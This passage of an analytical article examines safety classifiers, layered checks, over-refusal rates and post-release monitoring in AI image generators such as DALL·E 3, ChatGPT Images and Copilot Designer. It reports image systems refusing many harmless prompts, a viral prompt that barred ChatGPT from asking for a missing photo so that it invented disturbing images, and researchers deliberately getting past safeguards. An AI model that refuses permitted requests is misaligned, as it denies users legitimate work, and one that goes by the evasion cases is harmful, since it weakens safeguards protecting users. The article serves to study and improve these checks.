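share of flags that are right = rd / [rd + (1 − r)f]

When r is 0.001, half the flags would be right only if f were about 0.09%, less than a hundredth of 10.4%.

The example combines rates from two test sets, so it doesn't describe DALL·E 3's performance. The general set probably contained many borderline pictures, which are harder to classify than pictures of everyday objects. But CIOL's *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (2026) reports a newer OpenAI count of about 4 billion images a week. At that scale, even a 0.1% false positive rate would mean about 4 million wrongly flagged images a week.

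A flag is much more likely to be right when the prompt often produces bad pictures. If 12% of the pictures from the picnic prompt are bad, the same classifier's flags are right about 55% of the time. A service that knows which words have strong associations can therefore justify a stricter check for prompts that contain them and a looser one for the rest.

### A second attempt instead of a refusal

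OpenAI also had DALL·E 3 retry a prompt when the classifier flagged the image as sexual, so that the user could still get a picture. The second attempt used a special setting in which the classifier steered the diffusion process away from images it would flag.

The method builds on *classifier guidance*. In its standard form, the generator adjusts its noise estimate at each step:

ε̂ = ε(c) − s × σₜ × ∇ log P(acceptable | yₜ)

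Here ε(c) is the usual estimate for the prompt, yₜ is the unfinished picture, σₜ is the amount of noise still in it and s is the strength of the steering. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which small changes to the picture would raise the classifier's score fastest. Removing the adjusted noise therefore moves the picture slightly in that direction. In the ideal case, the system draws a picture x with a probability proportional to

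p(x | c) × P(acceptable | x)^s

Suppose again that 12% of the picnic pictures show a half-naked person. If the classifier gives those pictures a 10% chance of being acceptable and the others a 95% chance, steering with s = 1 reduces the share showing a half-naked person to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.836), or about 1.4%.

But a retry without steering would also be harmless 88% of the time, because generation is random. OpenAI shows improved pictures but doesn't compare them with ordinary retries, so it is unclear how much the steering contributed. Steering should help most with strong associations, where an ordinary retry would probably fail in the same way.

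This method, too, fails if the classifier misses a bad picture the first time, because the system then makes no second attempt. Steering could also improve the score without removing what a person would object to, because image classifiers often respond to details that people don't notice.

When OpenAI described the steering method, it reported that the released version produced unsolicited suggestive images at a rate of 0.7% on prompts chosen to provoke them. But the released system also used rewritten prompts and an output classifier, so the figure reflects all the safeguards together and doesn't isolate the effect of any one.

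OpenAI's later account of its GPT-4o image generator describes refusals and blocking but doesn't mention a steered second attempt. This may be because GPT-4o generates images autoregressively, so a method that adjusts noise estimates wouldn't apply directly.

### Classifiers flag women more often

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three widely used classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged images of women as NSFW more often than images of men, even when the images showed common daily activities. The classifiers also wrongly flagged images of younger people and people with lighter skin more often.

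*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) tested three classifiers on artworks depicting nudity. Two had significantly higher false positive rates for female figures than for male ones. Because the artworks depicted nudity, this is some evidence that the gap in such pictures isn't simply due to women showing more skin, though the artworks may have differed in pose or style.

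The Pulitzer Center's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), an investigation published with The Guardian, found that commercial AI tools also rated photos of women as more sexually suggestive than those of men, especially photos involving exercise or pregnancy. According to The Story Exchange, Microsoft's algorithm classified a photo of a pregnant woman's belly as suggestive with 90% confidence.

This is relevant to DALL·E 3 because OpenAI used a Microsoft service to correct its classifier's training labels, though it is uncertain whether both used the same version. If the service gave harmless pictures of women higher scores, OpenAI's single threshold would have relabelled more of them as sexual, and the classifier would have learned the same bias. The manual check of 1,024 images could have revealed this, but OpenAI published no breakdown by gender.

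A biased output classifier could make harmless pictures of women harder to get, much as the filter on DALL·E 2's training data made them rarer. *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023) recommends that developers block images above a threshold of explicitness while treating different groups as equally as possible.

The easiest way to reduce false alarms for women would be to loosen the threshold for pictures that show them, but this would let through more unsolicited sexual images, and DALL·E 3 had a worse problem with those for women than for men. Retraining the classifier on more ordinary pictures of women, correctly labelled as harmless, would be better because it could reduce false alarms without letting more sexual images through.

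The same bias complicates research on generators. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) compared how often a standard detector flagged generated images of women and men. The paper acknowledges that such detectors tend to flag women more, so a difference between the two groups could come from the generator, the detector or both.

### The layers in ChatGPT Images

OpenAI's newer systems run more checks, some of them with more capable models. In ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, text classifiers could block a request before it reached the image system. A safety reasoning model then checked all the generator's inputs and the finished image.

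OpenAI tested these layers in both standard mode and thinking mode, using prompts designed to produce forbidden images. To measure what each layer would catch, it generated the images anyway and had an automated grader judge each one ten times.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that violated policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Violations caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
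| Violations caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Violations caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Violations missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Thinking mode produced fewer forbidden images because OpenAI had trained it to turn harmful requests into safe ones. The violations that remained were harder to catch, especially by checking the prompt. Overall, both modes gave a safe result for just over 99% of the attempts.

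The combined detection rate of 96.1% overstates how well the checks would catch spurious associations, because it includes violations caught by the prompt check. When a harmless prompt produces a violating image, only the image check can catch it. In this test, the image check missed 12.7% of the violations in standard mode and 23.1% in thinking mode. It could do better or worse on violating images from ordinary prompts, since these may look quite different from ones that someone deliberately requested.

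OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.5 (September 2026) kept the same basic structure but used language models for the first check on the request. Its safety reasoning model also takes the user's intent into account. That should help it identify harmless requests that sound violent. It might also make the model more likely to allow a bad image when the prompt was innocent, although OpenAI hasn't published a test of this.

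Images 2.5 came in two versions, Sunburst and Flare. On another set of prompts designed to produce forbidden images, Sunburst showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of the prompts and Flare for 1.41%, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0. None of these differences was statistically significant. For sexual content, the rate was 0.52% for Sunburst and 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages fit a set of 193 prompts, which would mean one unsafe image for Sunburst and four for Images 2.0.

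Such rates depend on the test. In April, Images 2.0 let through unsafe images in less than 0.9% of attempts in either mode, about half the rate that OpenAI reported for it in September.

OpenAI warned in both cases that its test prompts don't represent ordinary use, so the results are hard to apply to spurious associations. A test full of requests for violence can measure whether the system blocks violence, but not how often "a boy in a village" produces a gun. The rate for ordinary prompts is presumably much lower than 1%, but a system could improve on one kind of test without improving on the other. OpenAI has since released Images 2.6, and its *Deployment safety* page lists a new system card on safety evaluations and safeguards.

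### When the checks refuse too much

Developers can catch more bad images by refusing more requests, so a detection rate means little without a measure of *over-refusal*, the refusal of acceptable requests. To measure both, Cheng and colleagues collected 4,600 harmless prompts that sounded risky and 1,785 harmful ones, then tested several systems on all the harmful prompts and a sample of the harmless ones.

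| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts that led to a refusal or a safe image |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 51.7% | 82.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 35.9% | 62.2% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| DALL·E 3 through the developer interface | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2.0% | 19.5% |

Systems that handled harmful prompts more safely generally also refused more harmless ones (correlation of 0.898 across systems and types of content). Through the developer interface, however, DALL·E 3 did better than Imagen 3 on both measures. Cheng and colleagues credit DALL·E 3's text filter, which uses a language model and can take context into account.

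FLUX1.1 Pro, which relied on an external checker for finished images, refused 86.5% of the harmless prompts in the violence category. A video game scene can look violent and still be harmless, but a checker that processes only the image has little basis for classifying it as acceptable.

These rates overstate what ordinary users experience. Cheng and colleagues had a language model write the prompts to sound risky, and kept those that another image model tended to refuse. The harmless prompts also led to harmful images, at average rates between 5.4% and 10.8%, but these rates don't reliably measure unsolicited content. The automated judges flagged many of the images for copyright reasons, and human checks suggest that a few percent of the supposedly harmless prompts were in fact harmful.

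Cheng and colleagues also tried to reduce over-refusal by having a language model rewrite the harmless prompts. For prompts about illegal activities, DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT fell from 74% to 3%. However, only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept the original meaning.

In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour described the 2025 launch of GPT-4o's image generator as part of a shift from blanket refusals in sensitive areas to a more precise focus on real-world harm.

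OpenAI tested that generator on prompts from people who were trying to get around the safeguards. The prompt and image checks avoided unsafe output 95.5% of the time and avoided over-refusal 94.1% of the time. When the chat model could also refuse requests, the first score rose to 97.1% but the second fell to 85.6%.

On prompts meant to reflect real use, the chat model's refusals made little difference. The safety score rose from 92.9% to 93.2%, and the score for avoiding over-refusal fell from 99.6% to 99.3%. OpenAI doesn't explain why the safety scores were lower here than on the adversarial prompts. But it drew the realistic prompts from across its safety categories, so they were probably riskier than a random sample of requests. The remaining 7% therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong.

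## Monitoring and correction after release

A service that produces billions of pictures a week will show users some failures that its tests and checks missed. Correction is a repeating process in which the company learns of a failure, someone reproduces it, engineers add a quick block, and they may later fix the cause in the model.

### Where the signals come from

| Signal | What it finds best | What it tends to miss |
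|---|---|---|
| User reports | Shocking additions, such as a gun | Patterns across many people's pictures, and small details that users overlook |
| Staff reports | Failures that take patience to find | Subjects and languages that employees don't think to try |
| Sampled outputs | Common features, including dull ones | Failures on rare prompts |
| Press coverage | Striking failures that readers can repeat | Anything too dull or too rare for a story |

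Suppose again that one word adds unrequested guns to 9,000 of the 3 billion pictures a model makes each week. A random sample of 100,000 pictures would probably contain none of them. If one in 500 of the affected users complained, the company would get 18 reports a week, which would be far more useful than the sample if somebody noticed that the 18 prompts shared a word. Sampling works better for a model that draws nearly all doctors as men. Few people would report a single male doctor, but 200 sampled pictures of doctors would make the pattern obvious.

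User reports often lack the details engineers need. In *Transient or service-side regression for image generation?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user describes poor results from uploading a badly faded colour print with the prompt "Restore photo." The fault seemed to have gone by the time the user posted, and further experiments suggested that the file format mattered. The user had also given the language model a much longer definition of "Restore photo" beforehand, so anyone who entered only those two words would not have repeated the same test.

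Because generation is random, an engineer may not see the failure at first, even with the right prompt, files and model version. Twenty attempts at the invented picnic prompt have a 92% chance of producing at least one half-naked person. If a fault appears in only 1% of pictures, the chance of seeing it in 20 attempts is 18%, so an engineer who stops there will often dismiss a valid report.

A repair is hard to confirm for the same reason. Even if an engineer changed nothing, a set of 20 new picnic pictures would be free of the error about 8% of the time.

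### Why monitoring for misuse overlooks innocent users

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.5 reports broader "online and offline monitoring". Online monitoring normally means checks while the service handles a request, and offline monitoring means later review. OpenAI gives the most detail on offline review for biological risks. Automated systems and human reviewers look for misuse, partly using the image monitor's analysis, and OpenAI suspends some accounts when it detects "ongoing patterns of misuse".

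That approach works for catching people who want forbidden pictures, since they tend to try repeatedly from the same account. The people affected by a spurious association are more scattered. The 9,000 pictures with unrequested guns might be spread across almost 9,000 accounts, so a system that reviewed only accounts with three or more flagged pictures would find hardly any of them. Checking the prompts wouldn't help either, because these users didn't ask for guns.

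A service that counted each flagged output against the account could also mistake an innocent user's repeated attempts for misuse. Twenty-five attempts at the picnic picture would produce three half-naked people on average, even if the user was trying to avoid them.

A developer could also find associations by grouping the same flags by the words in the prompt instead of by account. In the gun example, prompts containing the word produce 30,000 pictures a week. A classifier that detected 90% of the guns would flag 27% of those pictures. If it flagged 0.1% of other pictures, the word would stand out even in a small sample of the 30,000. OpenAI's system card doesn't describe this kind of comparison.

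Grouping by word works only for features that a classifier already detects. It could find guns and nudity, but not charity logos unless the developer built a logo detector. It would also miss bad pictures that the classifier wrongly passed, which are the ones most likely to have reached users.

Another of OpenAI's changes may help more. The company says it examined how harms appear in actual use and now evaluates pictures more by their real risk of harm than by whether they match a list of categories. This approach can count a harmful picture regardless of what the user intended. But OpenAI's published failure rates for Images 2.5 still don't cover ordinary use.

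### The photograph that wasn't there

In June 2026, a prompt spread on X in which users asked ChatGPT to restore an attached photo without attaching one. Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* credits the discovery to user Kris Kashtanova. The prompt also included instructions not to ask questions or request the file again, according to TechNews' *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), published on 8 June. ChatGPT invented photographs, many of them grotesque or surreal.

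Android Authority tried the prompt on ChatGPT and on Google's Gemini, both with no file and with a blank white image.

| | No file attached | Blank white image attached |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Replied that there was no image | Invented strange and sometimes disgusting pictures |
| Gemini | Invented pictures, most of them fairly harmless | Returned the white image |

Gemini's third invented picture was so disturbing that the outlet decided not to publish it. ChatGPT replied correctly when no file was attached, which conflicts with what other users had reported. OpenAI may already have changed something, or the result may vary between attempts, and a few tries by one journalist aren't enough to tell which.

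When Android Authority asked ChatGPT about one of its pictures, the chatbot called the picture "a hallucinated scene". That reply is weak evidence about the cause, since a language model can write a plausible explanation without any record of what happened inside the image generator.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI investigated and added safeguards against similar prompts. OpenAI also said it was working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing image. The security firm Mindgard had obtained more violent and graphic pictures by altering the prompt, but it was deliberately trying to get past the safeguards.

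OpenAI hasn't published a detailed explanation of the pictures, so the mechanism is a matter of inference. In a normal restoration, the photograph supplies nearly all the content and the words describe only the repair. If c is the prompt and y is the photograph, the system draws its result x from p(x | c, y). Without a photograph, it has to fill in y as well:

p(x | c) = Σ p(y | c) × p(x | c, y)

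The sum runs over every photograph that could have gone with the request. The prompt barely describes the photograph, so the model has to fill in the people, setting and mood from learned associations. The ban on questions probably made this more likely by steering the chat model away from asking for the file, as Android Authority also guesses.

This explains why ChatGPT produced a picture but not why the picture was often disturbing. Perhaps the words "restore" and "photo" tend to appear with old, damaged photographs, which the model associates with horror.

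People also share the strangest results and ignore the dull ones. If 20,000 people tried the prompt and 1% got a disturbing picture, there would still be 200 disturbing pictures to post. But selective sharing can't be the whole explanation, since Android Authority found that ChatGPT's results were never really normal. To check whether the word "restore" is responsible, a tester could replace it with "brighten" and count the disturbing pictures. If the rate stayed the same, the better explanation would be that the generator had almost nothing to work from.

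### A filter failure or a missing question

Mindgard treated the episode as a failure of ChatGPT's safeguards. OpenAI attributed it partly to prompts that referred to a file that didn't exist, and said the product should have asked for the photo. Both explanations could be true, but they call for different fixes.

If the system asked for the missing file, it would avoid inventing both disturbing images and harmless ones. Safety filters have no reason to block a harmless picture of a stranger, but it is useless to someone who wants a grandmother's portrait restored. Asking would help only when the file is missing. In Android Authority's test, ChatGPT received a blank file and invented a scene, so the system would also need to recognise when a photograph contains nothing to restore.

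A better output check would work regardless of what caused the bad picture, so it would also protect users from undiscovered failures. Any forbidden picture that reached a user had passed the output check, which is a failure of the check even without a photograph. OpenAI therefore had reason to make both repairs. The output check's failure is more worrying because the same check has to catch unsolicited content from every other prompt.

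It is also debatable how ordinary the prompt was. People who knew they had attached nothing and told ChatGPT not to ask were playing a game with it, even if they didn't expect nudity or gore. A photo could also be missing by accident. MacRumors' *ChatGPT is Down for Images and Files* (2026) reports an outage on 8 September during which some uploads failed to process, which could leave a user believing that a photo had arrived when it hadn't. But few such users would also forbid questions, so ChatGPT would be more likely to ask them for the file.

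### Copilot Designer

A Microsoft employee reported problems with the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, and his complaint was partly about how Microsoft handled such reports. Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead, tested the tool, which used OpenAI's DALL·E 3, for months and, according to Windows Central, first warned the company in December 2023. On 6 March 2024 he wrote to Lina Khan, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. He said that one of the most concerning risks was that the product could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user", as WHDH quotes the letter.

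Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* describes the results of two of the prompts. "Pro-choice" produced demons feasting on infants and Darth Vader holding a drill to a baby's head, and "car accident" produced sexualised women beside the wreck. Nothing in either prompt called for this content. The television network CNBC, which broke the story, generated similar images itself, so the evidence didn't come from Jones alone.

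It is easier to test for a spurious association with "car accident" than with "pro-choice". Advertisements and motor shows have long posed models beside cars, so the model may have learned to associate the word "car" with women. A tester could check this by comparing the outputs with those for "train accident". "Pro-choice" doesn't describe a scene, so the model has to rely on the pictures that usually accompany the phrase. Opponents of abortion also use the phrase, sometimes with violent imagery, which might explain the infants but not Darth Vader. IT Brew (2024) reports that Jones blamed "the lack of cleaning" of the training data, but he inferred this from the outputs.

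Quartz reports that his complaint also alleged a vulnerability that let him bypass DALL·E 3's safeguards. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft’s Copilot* reports that it also covered images of Disney-branded handguns and of Elsa from *Frozen* in the wreckage of Gaza. A user might well have requested those images, so they are poor evidence of what innocent prompts produce.

Jones had asked Microsoft to withdraw the tool, but it refused. The company told reporters it had recommended its "robust internal reporting channels" (Fortune, 2024), whereas Jones said he had spent three months trying to get the problems addressed. In a separate letter, he asked Microsoft's board for an independent review of how the company handled reports of AI incidents.

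By 11 March, five days after the letter to the FTC, Microsoft had blocked several phrases. It attributed the changes to continuous monitoring. The timing suggests that publicity sped up the response, though Microsoft may already have been preparing the blocks.

### Blocking a phrase and removing an association

The blocked phrases included "pro-choice", "pro-life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff (2024) tried them and received a message that something might have triggered "Microsoft's Responsible AI guidelines".

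A company can add such a block quickly, without retraining the model, but the block stops harmless pictures as well as bad ones from that exact phrase. Campaigners on both sides of the abortion debate could no longer use their own names for themselves in prompts, and a simple phrase match would presumably also refuse "a station clock at four twenty". "Car accident" wasn't among the blocked phrases that Stuff and GZERO Media listed, perhaps because the words are too useful to block.

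An invented example shows how differently a block and a repair affect related prompts. The percentages are the shares of pictures with violent content.

| Prompt | Before | After blocking "pro-choice" | After removing the association |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A pro-choice rally" | 30% | No pictures | 1% |
| "An abortion rights rally" | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| "A voting rights rally" | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Before the block, swapping "voting rights" for "pro-choice" gives A = 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29. The block stops the service from drawing the picture, but a tester with direct access to the model would still measure 0.29. The association also persists for "abortion rights", a phrase with a similar meaning that nobody thought to block.

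Microsoft received the reports and the bad publicity, but a lasting repair would have been harder for it to make because OpenAI had developed the model and controlled the training data. Microsoft's blocks also did not protect people who used DALL·E 3 through other products.

Blocking a phrase is a sensible first response when it produces pictures of mutilated infants, since new training data or fine-tuning takes time and can damage other outputs. But once the phrase is blocked, users can no longer report bad pictures, and reviewers won't find any in their samples. If the company stops there, it won't know when a new model has made the block unnecessary, so engineers have to keep testing the phrase with the block switched off.

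### What outsiders can learn

Incident databases collect failures that have become public. The OECD record of the WhatsApp stickers contains a machine-written summary, labels for the type of harm, the severity, the industry and the people affected, and a list of news articles. The labels need checking, since this record gives the business function of a consumer messaging feature as "Research and development".

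Nobody can calculate a failure rate from such a record, because it doesn't count the prompts people tried or the stickers that had no problem. It also doesn't show which words were responsible or what Meta changed. Its only mention of a possible fix is a comment on one article, also machine-written, that the problem was "possibly fixed later".

The number of records in incident databases is also a poor measure of harm, because it depends on what the press covers. OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) describes a fault of about four hours that caused no reported harm beyond inconvenience. An association that added a charity's logo to thousands of pictures would have no record if no journalist noticed it. The databases are more useful as a source of prompts that testers can rerun on newer models.

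Developers could supply much of the missing information. They have the prompts, the pictures and the user reports, and they know which changes they made. OpenAI publishes similar detail about outages. In a write-up of an image-generation failure in July 2026, it gives recovery times to the minute, identifies a GPU-memory problem and describes the corrected software. It also says it will add stress tests that simulate real traffic before future updates. In its reported statement on the missing photograph, OpenAI mentions new safeguards and a plan to ask the user a question, but does not say how many people received disturbing pictures or why the output check failed to block them.

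A reasonable argument for some of this secrecy is that the exact prompt that produces a forbidden picture can help people who want one, while the details of a memory fault are of little use to them. But OpenAI could publish the number of confirmed reports, its response times and the failure rate before and after the repair without revealing any prompts.
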